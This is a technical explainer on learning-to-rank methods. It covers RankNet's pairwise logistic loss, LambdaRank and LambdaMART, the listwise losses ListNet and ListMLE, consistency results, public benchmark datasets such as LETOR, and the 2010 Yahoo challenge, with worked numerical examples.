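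With a target of 0.75, the loss never falls below 0.56, even when the model's probability is exactly right. This minimum depends only on the target, so it doesn't change which scores are best. *A Survey on E-Commerce Learning to Rank* (2024) nevertheless treats it as a weakness and describes FRank, a later method whose loss can reach zero. FRank and RankNet performed almost equally on the OHSUMED medical searches, where *Ranking Measures and Loss Functions in Learning to Rank* lists an NDCG over the top ten of 0.443 for FRank and 0.441 for RankNet.

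### The gradient

The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is P − t. When the preference is certain (t = 1), gradient descent therefore pushes the preferred page's score up and the other page's score down, both in proportion to 1 − P, the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. This probability is 0.88 at a score difference of −2, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 at a score difference of 2.

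Training can change the scores only through the network's weights. For any weight w, the chain rule gives

slope of the loss = (P − t) × (slope of s(i) − slope of s(j)),

where each slope is the rate of change as w changes. Both scores come from the same network, so one update for a pair works as follows:

1. Run the network on page i and store the values inside it.
2. Run it on page j with the same weights and store those values too.
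3. Calculate P from the two scores.
4. Work backwards through each stored run to find how that page's score depends on every weight.
5. Subtract the second set of slopes from the first, multiply by P − t, and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

RankNet uses backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, on two copies of a network that share their weights. After training, a single copy scores each page.

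### One step on the four-page example

With a weighted sum of features, the gradient of a page's score with respect to the weights is its feature vector, so each pair's gradient is P − 1 times its difference vector. If both weights start at zero, all the scores are zero and P is 0.5 for every pair. The five difference vectors, the same ones as for Ranking SVM, add up to (5, 3), so the total gradient is −0.5 × (5, 3) = (−2.5, −1.5).

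Adding up the pushes on each page gives the same result. A gets +0.5 from each of its three pairs. B gets +0.5 from two pairs and −0.5 from its pair with A.

| Page | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Total push | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | +1.5 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.15 |

Multiplying each page's push by its features and adding the results gives (2.5, 1.5), the direction that lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (0.25, 0.15). This step puts all five pairs in the correct order and lowers the total loss from 3.47 to 2.70. The pushes shrink but don't reach zero, and A's is still +1.25.

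The first version of RankNet updated the weights after every pair. Burges explains that it is much faster to add up the gradients for each page's score first, then run one backward pass per page. For 100 pages spread evenly over five grades, this takes 100 backward passes instead of 8,000. Training time had grown almost with the square of the number of pages per query, and this change made it almost proportional to that number. LambdaRank built on this method by multiplying each pair's gradient by the pair's effect on a measure such as NDCG.

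### Which probabilities fit together

Scores can't match every set of targets. As in the Bradley–Terry model, targets of 0.6 for A above B and for B above C imply about 0.69 for A above C. In general, for pages i, j and k,

t(i,k) = t(i,j)t(j,k) / (1 + 2t(i,j)t(j,k) − t(i,j) − t(j,k)).

Burges and colleagues call this a consistency requirement. Confidence grows along a chain of items, so if each item ranks above the next with probability 0.6, five such links imply that the first ranks above the last with probability 0.88. If each probability is 0.5, the implied probability is also 0.5, however long the chain is.

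They also proved that setting a target for each neighbouring pair in any ordering of the pages determines the targets for all other pairs. The theorem allows targets of exactly 0 and 1, but the formula can be undefined for those values. If A and C are both certain to beat B, it gives 0/0 for A against C, because those two targets don't determine which of them is better.

RankNet can still train on inconsistent targets, but no set of scores will match them all. If the targets for A over B, B over C and A over C are all 0.6, the best scores give probabilities of 0.57 for the first two pairs and 0.63 for the third. If A is certain to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. RankNet assumes that preferences strengthen along a chain, which may not be true of people's preferences.

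### The objection to Bradley–Terry

Burges and colleagues noted that exp(score) could serve as an item's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, but they considered the assumption that such strengths exist "overly restrictive". Their example was a ranking in which A is certain to beat B and C, and B is certain to beat C. A can beat B with probability 1 only if B's strength is 0. But then B has no chance of beating C if C's strength is positive, and the formula gives 0/0 if C's strength is also 0.

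This objection applies to the targets, not to the model's own probabilities. A network's scores are finite, so exp(score) is always positive and can serve as a Bradley–Terry strength. RankNet's formula for P is then exactly the Bradley–Terry formula and, like Bradley–Terry, can't produce a probability of 1. Later researchers have dropped the distinction, and *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (2018) calls RankNet's formula the Bradley–Terry model.

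A statistician fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to unanimous preferences has no finite estimate to report. Burges and colleagues, however, needed only a good ranking, so they tested the network after each pass through the training data and kept the version that ranked a separate set of queries best.

### Logistic, hinge and exponential losses

Chen and colleagues write the losses of Ranking SVM, RankBoost and RankNet as the same sum over preference pairs, each with a different function of the score difference. The table also gives the push on each score, which is the size of the loss's slope.

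| Score difference | Hinge: loss | Hinge: push | Exponential: loss | Exponential: push | Logistic: loss | Logistic: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The exponential and logistic losses are almost equal for pairs correctly ordered by a wide margin, and neither reaches zero. The hinge loss is zero once the score difference reaches 1. For badly misordered pairs, the hinge and logistic losses grow linearly, while the exponential loss grows exponentially. At a score difference of −10, the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 for the hinge and logistic losses and about 22,000 for the exponential loss.

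For items with two relevance grades, the logistic and exponential losses have a theoretical advantage over the hinge loss. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) proves that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scoring function, minimizing the logistic or exponential loss leads to the best possible AUC, the share of relevant–irrelevant pairs in the right order. This isn't always true of the hinge loss. When labels are uncertain, the expected hinge loss for a single pair is lowest when the two scores differ by exactly 1. Three items with different chances of being relevant can't all be exactly 1 apart, and the best compromise may not put them in the right order. Squaring the hinge loss removes this problem.

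The result doesn't apply directly to web search. Gao and Zhou note that in 2010 John Duchi and colleagues studied queries that each have their own set of preferences, and found all three losses inconsistent even with little noise.

Test results don't show a clear winner either. On OHSUMED, Chen and colleagues report an NDCG over the top ten of 0.441 for RankNet, 0.430 for RankBoost and 0.414 for Ranking SVM. But Chapelle and Keerthi got the same figure for Ranking SVM when they stopped its training early, and training it fully brought it level with RankNet. The methods also use different kinds of scoring function, so the differences in their results can't be attributed to the loss alone.

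In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) later compared the same loss functions for tuning language models directly on preference pairs. They found similar performance after adjusting, for each loss, the strength of the regularization that limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

### Wrong labels

Suppose assessors reverse a pair 10% of the time. If the ranker can set that pair's score difference freely, the logistic loss is lowest at a difference of 2.20, the exponential loss at 1.10 and the hinge loss at 1. The errors limit the size of the difference, but all three losses still put the pair in the right order.

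Wrong labels do more damage when pairs share model weights, as they do in any real ranker. The exponential loss is the most vulnerable because it doesn't limit the influence of a single wrong pair. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009), by one of RankBoost's creators, compares the exponential and logistic losses for classifiers. AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss, can give a mislabelled example unlimited weight, while a logistic version of boosting gives it a weight of at most 1 and tolerates noise much better. Burges and colleagues had likewise expected RankNet's loss to handle noisy labels better than a squared loss, because it grows only linearly.

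The logistic loss limits each pair's push on the scores, but one mislabeled pair can still outweigh several correct ones. For example, a ranker might have one feature and five preference pairs to train on. In four correct pairs, the preferred page's feature is higher by 1. In the fifth, an assessor preferred the wrong page, whose feature is lower by 5. A positive weight would order the four correct pairs properly, but all three losses are lowest at a negative weight, which satisfies only the wrong pair. At a weight of zero, every pair has the same push on its scores, but the wrong pair affects the weight five times as much as each correct pair, which is more than all four combined.

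The underlying problem is that these losses are convex, so the penalty for a wrong pair keeps growing as its score difference gets worse. Freund cites a proof by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that random label noise can make any boosting method with a convex loss fail. In their example, a majority vote of 21 features classifies every item correctly, but flipping 10% of the labels makes both AdaBoost and the logistic version perform much worse.

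A bounded loss avoids this. Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, proposed replacing RankNet's loss with 1 − P, which never exceeds 1. This loss is symmetric, meaning that its values at d and −d always add up to 1. Haddad proved that the better of two scoring functions still has the lower expected loss when fewer than half the labels flip at random, independently of the features and at the same rate for every query. Haddad also listed the hinge loss as symmetric, but its values at d and −d add up to a constant only when d is between −1 and 1.

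RankNet's loss has no such guarantee. If 10% of the training pairs are labeled in the wrong order, a ranker that orders every pair correctly with a score difference of 10 has an average loss of 1.00, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every page the same score. With score differences of 2.2, the same ranking has a loss of only 0.33. The loss of 1.00 is due to the large score differences, which training can reduce, so it doesn't mean that RankNet will learn a bad order whenever some labels are wrong.

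The bounded loss is also harder to minimize because it isn't convex. In the one-feature example, the total loss is lowest at large positive weights, where it approaches 1. But gradient descent from a weight of zero moves in the negative direction and gets stuck near −0.2, where the total is 2.47.

### The search test

Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on 17,004 English queries from the US market, each with up to 1,000 pages. They described each page with 569 features and used two-thirds of the queries for training, one-sixth for choosing when to stop and one-sixth for testing. Assessors had rated one or more pages per query from 1 to 5, and every unrated page counted as 0.

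These ratings came from earlier evaluations of top-ranked pages, so even a page rated "poor" could be quite relevant. The researchers added a random 2% of the unrated pages as clearer examples of bad pages. This produced 384,314 training pages and 3,464,289 pairs.

"Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent" compares a linear RankNet and a two-layer RankNet with ten hidden units against RankProp and PRank. RankProp trains a linear scoring function on one page at a time. It fits a numerical target for each page, then adjusts the targets to reflect the order that the function currently produces. The paper also tests three versions of PRank, which learns grade boundaries.

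| Method | NDCG, top 15 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet, two-layer | 0.488 | 5 h 51 min |
| RankNet, linear | 0.477 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 min |
| PRank, average of many models | 0.454 | 10 h 23 min |
| PRank, linear | 0.412 | 11 min |
| PRank, with products of features | 0.327 | 39 h 52 min |

The margins of error are about 0.01. The gap between the two RankNet versions was not statistically significant, and a separate rank test was significant only at the 16% level. On the training queries, the two-layer network scored 0.500 and the linear one 0.479. Burges and colleagues concluded that the linear network had reached its limit, while the two-layer one might improve with more data. A hidden layer had helped on their artificial data, for which another small network generated the grades. After training on 12,500 of these vectors, a two-layer RankNet ordered 97.7% of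 pairs correctly, compared with 90.1% for a linear one. With only 100 vectors, the two were equal.

Comparing linear RankNet with RankProp is the best test of the loss, because both learn a linear function. Burges and colleagues thought the comparison clearly showed the benefit of training on pairs. However, RankNet's lead is only 0.017, the margins of error overlap slightly, and they reported no direct test of the difference. They also didn't compare RankNet with Ranking SVM or RankBoost, so the experiment can't show that the logistic loss was better than other pairwise losses.

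Another weakness is that only about 1% of the 2.7 million test pages had ratings, or roughly ten per query. A ranker that put an excellent but unrated page first would lose points, which probably partly explains the low scores. The test may also have favoured rankers that returned the same pages as the systems in the earlier evaluations.

### RankNet in Microsoft's search engine

Microsoft put RankNet into use in 2005, the year the paper appeared. That June, the general manager of MSN Search, now Bing, announced a new ranker in the blog post *Local, Relevance, and Japan!*. It was based on a neural network "which we internally call 'RankNet'". The post reported better relevance, with particularly large gains in Japan, but gave no measurements. Its main example was the query "pbs evolution videos", for which the official PBS page had moved to first place.

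RankNet also trained much faster than the previous system, The Flying Dutchman, which could learn only linear functions and needed several days on a cluster of computers. According to Microsoft Research, RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine, though a 2015 Microsoft news story gives the time as one day on one PC. Burges came to think that training speed mattered more than the choice of algorithm, provided the model was flexible enough, because faster training allowed more experiments and larger datasets.

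*Neural Models for Information Retrieval* (2017) describes RankNet as an industry favourite for many years. It was the first of three generations of rankers at Microsoft. Its training put too much weight on pages far down the list, and its successors put more on the few results at the top.

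## Choosing between pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

RankNet gives every preference pair equal weight, whether the two pages rank near first place or near ninetieth. Researchers tried to fix this either by giving more weight to the pairs that most affect a measure such as NDCG, or by dropping pairs and computing the loss on a query's whole list of results.

### Three families of loss

*Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009) divided ranking methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise families, whose losses differ in how many items enter each term.

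| Family | Items in one term | Example of a term | What a low loss gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | one | (score − grade)² | scores close to the grades |
| Pairwise | two | log(1 + exp(−score difference)) | pairs in the correct order |
| Listwise | all items for a query | −log(probability of the correct order) | a correct list, with extra weight on the top in some versions |

The choice affects only training. In all three families, the finished ranker usually scores one item at a time and sorts by score.

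Two sets of scores for the four-page example show how the first two families can disagree. The grades are 2, 1, 0 and 0.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Order | Squared error | Pairwise logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | correct | 4 | 1.19 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0, 0 | A and B reversed | 0.61 | 1.59 |

The first set is correct except that every score is 1 too high. The pairwise loss ignores this shift, but the squared error counts it, and the second set has the lower squared error despite its wrong order. The second set would be better for someone who needs to know roughly how good each page is.

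### Why counting pairs neglects the top

In the earlier four-page example, the order A, C, D, B has a higher NDCG than B, A, C, D despite having one more wrong pair. Longer lists can make this conflict between NDCG and the number of wrong pairs much worse. In their 2006 paper on LambdaRank, Burges and colleagues imagined a query with only two relevant pages, one ranked first and the other last. With 100 pages, this ranking has 98 wrong pairs. Moving the relevant pages to second and third place leaves only two wrong pairs, but NDCG falls slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69, because an irrelevant page is now at the top.

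They also argued that a ranker has limited capacity. Raising a relevant page from second place to first takes a much smaller change in its score than raising one from hundredth place, and helps the user more.

### LambdaRank: weighting each pair by its effect

LambdaRank changes RankNet's gradient directly. For each query, training works as follows:

1. Score the pages and sort them.
2. For each preference pair, calculate RankNet's push, 1 − P.
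3. Multiply the push by the amount NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places and the others stayed where they were.
4. Add up the pushes on each page and use the totals to update the model's weights.

For pages i and j at positions r(i) and r(j), the change in NDCG is

|2^g(i) − 2^g(j)| × |1/log(1 + r(i)) − 1/log(1 + r(j))| / (the highest possible DCG).

The wrong pairs in the two orders above get these weights:

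| Order | Wrong pair | NDCG gained by swapping |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | A should be above B | 0.203 |
| A, C, D, B | B should be above C | 0.055 |
| A, C, D, B | B should be above D | 0.019 |

When the scores are nearly equal, RankNet gives all three pairs equal weight, while LambdaRank gives the first pair almost three times as much weight as the other two combined.

Burges and colleagues chose this rule by experiment rather than deriving it from a loss. They tried ten plausible rules, including some that treated neighbouring pages as if springs connected them, and kept the one that worked best on web-search validation data. As long as the order stays the same, the rule is the gradient of RankNet's loss with each pair weighted by how much swapping its two pages would change NDCG. But the weights jump whenever two pages change places, so no equally simple loss formula covers every order.

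LambdaRank achieved higher NDCG than RankNet on artificial data and on queries from a commercial search engine. On the web queries, a linear LambdaRank roughly matched a two-layer RankNet when NDCG covered most of the top ten. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant on a company's internal search data, which had only 400 queries.

### Does LambdaRank maximize NDCG?

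Although NDCG isn't smooth for a single query, its average over thousands of queries can look like a smooth curve. Yue and Burges, in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, used this to test LambdaRank. They varied one weight at a time in trained networks and recalculated the average NDCG on the training queries. With 100 queries the curves were ragged, but with 10,000 they were fairly smooth and peaked very close to the weights LambdaRank had found.

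They also tried to maximize NDCG directly. Their method moved all the weights a little in a random direction, then in the opposite one, and used the difference in NDCG to estimate the slope. On web data, a linear network trained this way reached an NDCG of 0.677 over the top ten test results, compared with 0.707 for LambdaRank. Even when averaged over 10,000 queries, NDCG still had many small jumps that made the estimates unreliable.

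Varying one weight at a time can miss an improvement that requires changing several together. Burges describes a stricter test that moves all the weights slightly in random directions. If NDCG falls in all of 459 such directions, the tester can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. Donmez, Svore and Burges, in *On the Local Optimality of LambdaRank*, adapted LambdaRank to four ranking measures, which only requires replacing the change in NDCG with the change in the chosen measure.

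These tests are good evidence that LambdaRank reaches a local maximum of NDCG on its training queries. A very different set of weights could still give a higher NDCG, and the best weights for the training queries may not be the best for new queries.

### LambdaMART: the same pushes with boosted trees

The type of model also mattered. Researchers at Microsoft trained boosted decision trees to classify each page into one of five grades, a pointwise method, and reported that this worked better than LambdaRank with a neural network. They suspected that trees suited their data better, so they combined trees with LambdaRank's gradient to make LambdaMART.

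LambdaMART combines LambdaRank with MART, a boosting method that builds a score by adding up many small regression trees. Each new tree predicts how the current scores should change, and in LambdaMART its targets are the LambdaRank gradients.

Suppose all four pages in the example start with a score of zero, and the sort happens to put them in the order B, A, C, D. Every P is then 0.5.

| Page | RankNet push | LambdaRank push |
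|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +0.24 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| C | −1 | −0.12 |
| D | −1 | −0.16 |

LambdaRank pushes A about five times as hard as B, and RankNet three times as hard. If the first tree makes only one split, the best fit to these pushes is "first feature above 1.5", which separates A from the rest. Each leaf's value is the sum of its pushes divided by the sum of their rates of change (a Newton step). This gives 2.0 for A and −0.89 for the other pages. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's score becomes 0.20 and the others' become −0.09. Later trees have to separate B from C and D.

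LambdaRank updates its weights after each query, but LambdaMART chooses each split using all the training data that reaches that point in the tree. A split can therefore worsen the rankings for some queries if it improves them for enough others.

### Losses on a whole list

Listwise methods must measure how well a set of scores fits an entire ordering. ListNet and ListMLE both use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from two items to any number. Each item has a strength of exp(score). The model draws the first item with probability proportional to strength, removes it, and repeats with the remaining items until none are left.

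If A, B, C and D have strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the probability of that order is

4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/8.

ListMLE, which Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, introduced, minimizes the negative logarithm of the correct order's probability. In this case, the loss is log 8, or about 2.08. With only two items, the probability of the correct order is

exp(s(1)) / (exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(1) − s(2)))),

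so the loss is exactly the pairwise logistic loss.

ListMLE needs a complete order, which grades rarely provide. When Xia and colleagues trained on graded medical searches, they randomly picked one order consistent with the grades. In the four-page example, the arbitrary choice between C and D adds log 2 to the loss, as much as placing A first. Liu notes that neither ListMLE nor ListNet explicitly discounts lower positions, so a listwise loss doesn't automatically give more weight to the top of the list.

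ListNet came a year earlier, in the paper *Learning to Rank*. It compares two probability distributions, one from the scores and one from the grades. A distribution over complete orders would be impractical, because even ten pages have 3,628,800 of them. ListNet therefore usually considers only which page comes first. The probability that page i comes first is

exp(s(i)) / (the sum of exp(s(j)) over all the pages),

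a formula known as the softmax. Applying it to the grades 2, 1, 0 and 0 gives targets of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The loss is the cross-entropy between the targets and the probabilities from the scores, and the push on each page is its target minus its current probability. With the strengths above, the current probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so A's score goes up and the others go down.

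For two pages whose grades differ by 1, this is RankNet's loss with a target of 0.73, and it is lowest at a score difference of 1. If the target gives all the probability to one page, the loss becomes the pairwise logistic loss again.

Xia and colleagues objected that ListNet can penalize a correct order because its score differences are too large. ListNet's accuracy also depends on how the developer converts labels into target scores. When they tested five conversions on artificial lists of 15 items, ListNet put 77% to 92% of the lists in exactly the right order, depending on the conversion. ListMLE, which needs no conversion, got 92%. However, these lists came with complete orders, which suit ListMLE better than graded data does.

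### When a low loss means a good ranking

Liu presents proofs that the losses of Ranking SVM, RankBoost, RankNet and ListMLE, suitably scaled, are all upper bounds on 1 − NDCG. Reducing any of them to zero would therefore produce a perfect ranking. But contradictory preferences keep the loss above zero, and Liu points out that the scores that minimize an upper bound may not minimize 1 − NDCG itself.

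Consistency is a stronger property. A loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the ranking error, given unlimited data and no restriction on the scoring function. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) proves that the inconsistency noted earlier for the hinge, exponential and logistic losses extends to convex pairwise losses in general, even with little noise.

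For example, suppose people make 20 comparisons among three pages:

| Preference | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| U above V | 5 |
| V above W | 1 |
| U above W | 10 |
| W above U | 4 |

The best order is U, V, W, which contradicts four of the judgments. But the pairwise logistic loss is lowest with scores of 1.16 for U, 0 for W and −0.70 for V. These scores rank W above V, although the only person who compared the two preferred V, so the resulting order contradicts five judgments. V's five losses to U lower its score a lot, while W's four wins over U keep its score higher.

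These preferences meet the paper's definition of low noise, because the net preference for U over W (6) is at least the sum of those for U over V (5) and V over W (1). Duchi and colleagues showed that requiring larger margins for stronger preferences doesn't solve the problem. Without a limit on noise, finding the best order is NP-hard, so a loss that a computer can always minimize efficiently can't be consistent in general unless P = NP.

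The counterexample depends on preferences that no Bradley–Terry model can fit. If everyone agrees that U beats V and V beats W, the model implies that U almost never loses to W, but in the counterexample U loses 4 times in 14. When the Bradley–Terry model does hold, the expected logistic loss for every pair is lowest at the true difference in log strength. One set of scores then minimizes every term and gives the right order, however unevenly people compared the pairs. The negative result therefore matters less for the logistic loss when one number per item explains people's choices well.

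Duchi and colleagues proposed a loss that is consistent under their low-noise condition. For each pair, it adds the other item's score minus the preferred item's, and a separate penalty keeps all the scores small. With a squared penalty, each item's best score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, this correctly ranks U first with 11, V second with −4 and W third with −7. However, the method favours items with more comparisons. An item that wins 60 of 100 has 20 more wins than losses, while one that wins 9 of 10 has only 8 more.

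They tested the new loss on 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens website, weighting each pair by the difference between its ratings. With 160,000 training pairs, the average error was 0.461, compared with 0.474 for both the hinge and logistic losses. The new loss had a lower error in all but one of the runs, though the gain was small. A follow-up paper, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012), instead combines many people's partial preferences before computing the loss. This restores consistency but requires enough judgments to combine for each query.

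Consistency results are more positive for pointwise and listwise losses. Xia and colleagues proved that ListNet and ListMLE, both listwise, are consistent under certain conditions, but their proof uses an error measure that counts a list as wrong unless every item is in its correct place. On that measure, swapping the last two results is as bad as reversing the whole list, so we can conclude little about NDCG from the proof.

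For DCG, a pointwise loss is enough. Expected DCG is highest when pages are sorted by expected gain, where the gain is 2^grade − 1, and squared error is lowest when each score equals the expected value of its target. The training target should therefore be the gain rather than the grade. Suppose one page certainly deserves a grade of 1, while another has a 40% chance of deserving a 2 and otherwise deserves a 0. The second page should rank first because its expected gain is higher (1.2 against 1), even though its expected grade is lower (0.8 against 1).

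A real ranker has limited features and data, so it can't predict every gain correctly, and the loss determines which mistakes remain. Training with squared error may use much of the model's capacity to predict values that don't affect the order, while LambdaRank concentrates training on mistakes that lower NDCG. This may be why LambdaRank does well in practice even though it lacks a comparable guarantee.

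### What to use now

The available judgments limit which losses can be used. LambdaRank needs grades to calculate the change in NDCG, and ListMLE needs an ordering. If the data contain only separate preference pairs, a pairwise loss is the natural choice. Reward models often train on two responses per prompt, and for two items the Plackett–Luce loss is the same as the pairwise logistic loss.

LambdaMART remains a standard method for ranking graded search results described by numerical features. The default ranking objective in XGBoost, an open-source library for boosted trees, is derived from LambdaMART.

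Some recent methods for rankers built on language models combine pairwise judgments with pointwise scores. zELO, from 2025, fits a Bradley–Terry model to pairwise judgments to obtain a score for each document, which can then serve as a pointwise training target. The method by Schmidt and colleagues described earlier also collects pairwise judgments and produces a score for each document.

A pointwise loss is better when the score is used for more than sorting. For example, a search engine may rank advertisements by the bid multiplied by the probability of a click. Suppose ad A bids $1.00 and has a 20% click probability, while ad B bids $1.80 and has a 10% probability. A is worth 20 cents per showing and B is worth 18. If both scores are too high by 1 before the logistic function turns them into probabilities, the estimates become 40% and 23%, and B ranks first. A pairwise loss doesn't penalize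 this error because the difference between the scores is unchanged.

Adding a pointwise term to a pairwise loss calibrates the scores by setting their overall level. The same score differences can minimize both terms. Suppose users click ad A in 20% of showings and ad B in 10%, independently. The pointwise logistic loss is lowest when the scores are −1.39 and −2.20, a difference of 0.81. Users click only A in 18% of showings and only B in 8%, so the pairwise logistic loss is lowest when the difference is log(18/8), which is also 0.81.

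A softmax loss with one term per click is instead lowest at log(20/10), or 0.69. Combining it with the pointwise logistic loss therefore forces a compromise between the two minima, so the predicted click probabilities will be slightly wrong even with unlimited data.

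## Testing on public datasets and the 2010 Yahoo challenge

RankNet's search test used Microsoft's private data, so nobody outside the company could repeat it or try another method on the same queries. LETOR, released in 2007, was the first public dataset for comparing learned rankers. Researchers can use such a dataset for offline tests, which compare rankers on stored queries and grades without showing results to users.

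### How an offline test works

A ranking dataset has one row for each query and candidate page. Qin and Liu (2013), in *Introducing LETOR 4.0 Datasets*, give an example that begins

2 qid:10032 1:0.056537 2:0.000000 3:0.666667

Here 2 is the grade, 10032 is the query's number and the rest are features. Feature 3 measures how often the query's words appear in the page's title. The publisher computes the features in advance, so every ranker gets the same inputs.

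The test has four steps:

1. Divide the queries into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of a query's pages together.
2. Train on the training queries, and use the validation queries to choose settings such as C in Ranking SVM or the number of rounds in RankBoost.
3. Rank the pages for each test query, calculate a measure such as NDCG for each query, and average the results.
4. Check whether the difference between two rankers could be due to chance.

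LETOR has few queries, so it comes in five parts. A researcher trains on three, validates on the fourth and tests on the fifth, then rotates the parts until each has served as the test set.

Researchers often use a paired t-test to check whether the difference between two rankers is statistically significant. The test takes the difference between their scores on each query and compares the average difference with its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference must reach about 0.03 to be significant with 50 queries, but only about 0.002 with the 6,983 test queries in Yahoo's larger set.

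The scoring script can also affect the result. Microsoft Research's script for LETOR 3.0 used Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original discount, which gives the top two positions equal weight, so its NDCG scores aren't comparable with Yahoo's. The LETOR script also left tied pages in the order of the input file, so a ranker that produced many ties could score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its quality.

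### The main datasets

Most of the figures below come from the *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*. Those for Istella, an Italian search engine, come from *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2021). The document column counts a page once for each query it appears under.

| Dataset | Queries | Documents | Features | Grades | Known faults |
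|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LETOR 3.0, Gov (2008) | 575 | 568,000 | 64 | 2 | Six small query sets; only about 2,000 relevant pages |
| LETOR 3.0, OHSUMED (2008) | 106 | 16,000 | 45 | 3 | Few queries; no ordinary irrelevant documents |
| LETOR 4.0 (2009) | 2,476 | 85,000 | 46 | 3 | Only about 34 documents per query |
| Yahoo set 1 (2010) | 29,921 | 709,877 | 519 | 5 | Unnamed features; hidden queries and pages |
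| Yahoo set 2 (2010) | 6,330 | 172,870 | 596 | 5 | The same; only 1,266 training queries |
| MSLR-WEB30K (2010) | 31,531 | 3.8 million | 136 | 5 | Hidden queries and pages; grades that Bing had retired |
| MSLR-WEB10K (2010) | 10,000 | about 1.2 million | 136 | 5 | A random sample of WEB30K, so not independent evidence |
| Istella (2016) | 33,018 | 10.5 million | 220 | 5 | No query or page text |

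TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists two other versions of Istella, a small one with 3.4 million rows and a large one with 26.8 million.

### How page selection biased early LETOR

Assessors cannot grade a million pages for every query, so the makers of a dataset have to select candidates. The first LETOR dataset included, for each web query, the top 1,000 pages by BM25 score and any other page that assessors had judged relevant. Pages with lower BM25 scores were therefore in the data only if they had been judged relevant.

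*Selection bias in the LETOR datasets* (Minka and Robertson, 2008) showed how badly this distorted the results. Minka and Robertson ranked the pages for 50 queries from TREC 2003 in reverse BM25 order, with the worst match first.

| Ranking | Queries with a relevant page first | NDCG, top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 12% | 0.183 |
| RankBoost | 26% | 0.279 |
| Ranking SVM | 42% | 0.347 |
| BM25 in reverse | 52% | 0.326 |

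For 26 of the 50 queries, at least one relevant page was outside the top 1,000, and reversing the order put a relevant page first. Learned rankers could exploit the same pattern. When Minka and Robertson gave a linear ranker both the BM25 score and its logarithm, it learned to favor pages with very low scores as well as those with very high ones. Such a ranker would perform very badly in a real search engine, where most pages with low scores are irrelevant.

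OHSUMED had a different problem. Its candidates were documents that expert searchers had retrieved, so even the irrelevant ones matched the query well. A ranker trained on them has no examples of ordinary irrelevant documents to learn from.

Minka and Robertson suggested dropping the relevant web pages outside the top 1,000, which cut the NDCG of reverse BM25 to zero. LETOR 3.0 adopted this fix for the web queries but left OHSUMED's selection as it was. The web task became reranking BM25 search results, so a ranker gets no credit for finding a page that BM25 missed. Minka and Robertson also proposed a more thorough fix, testing on the whole collection. This is practical even though training on every page often isn't, because testing only requires scoring each page once.

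The fix also left LETOR with too few queries to compare methods reliably. On TD2004, a set of 75 queries, RankBoost had the highest NDCG over the top ten of the eight methods that Microsoft Research tested, with 0.350 against Ranking SVM's 0.307. On NP2004, another set of 75, RankBoost came second to last, with 0.691 against Ranking SVM's 0.806. Some of this reversal may reflect a real difference between the tasks, because TD2004 queries seek a list of useful sites and NP2004 queries seek one particular page. But results on LETOR also failed to carry over to larger data. The Yahoo overview cites a listwise method, SoftRank, that beat squared error by 15.8% on TREC data but performed about as well as squared error on its creators' own web-search data.

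### The Yahoo challenge

Olivier Chapelle and Yi Chang of Yahoo organized a public contest to give researchers data closer to what search companies used. They drew queries at random from Yahoo's logs, so common queries could appear several times. For each query, they pooled the top five results from several rankers, including other companies' search engines, and professional editors graded the pages. The average query had 24 pages. In set 1, which came from the United States, half of the pages got a grade of 1 (fair) and 1.7% got a 4 (perfect).

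The contest ran from March 1 to May 31, 2010, and had two tracks. Track 1 used set 1. In track 2, teams ranked results for an Asian country with little training data of its own, and could also use the American data. Teams could submit a ranking every eight hours and saw their validation scores immediately, but the organizers kept the test scores secret until the end.

After the organizers removed fake teams, some created by people with up to 200 accounts, 1,055 teams remained, of which 383 submitted at least once. Track 1 received 3,711 submissions from 363 teams, and track 2 received 1,025 from 121.

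The teams competed on expected reciprocal rank (ERR). This measure assumes that a user reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying page. A page with grade g satisfies the user with probability

R(g) = (2^g − 1) / 16,

which is 0 for a grade of 0 and 15/16 for a grade of 4. A user who stops at position i contributes 1/i, so

ERR = the sum, over positions i, of (1/i) × R(g(i)) × (the product of 1 − R(g(j)) over all positions j above i).

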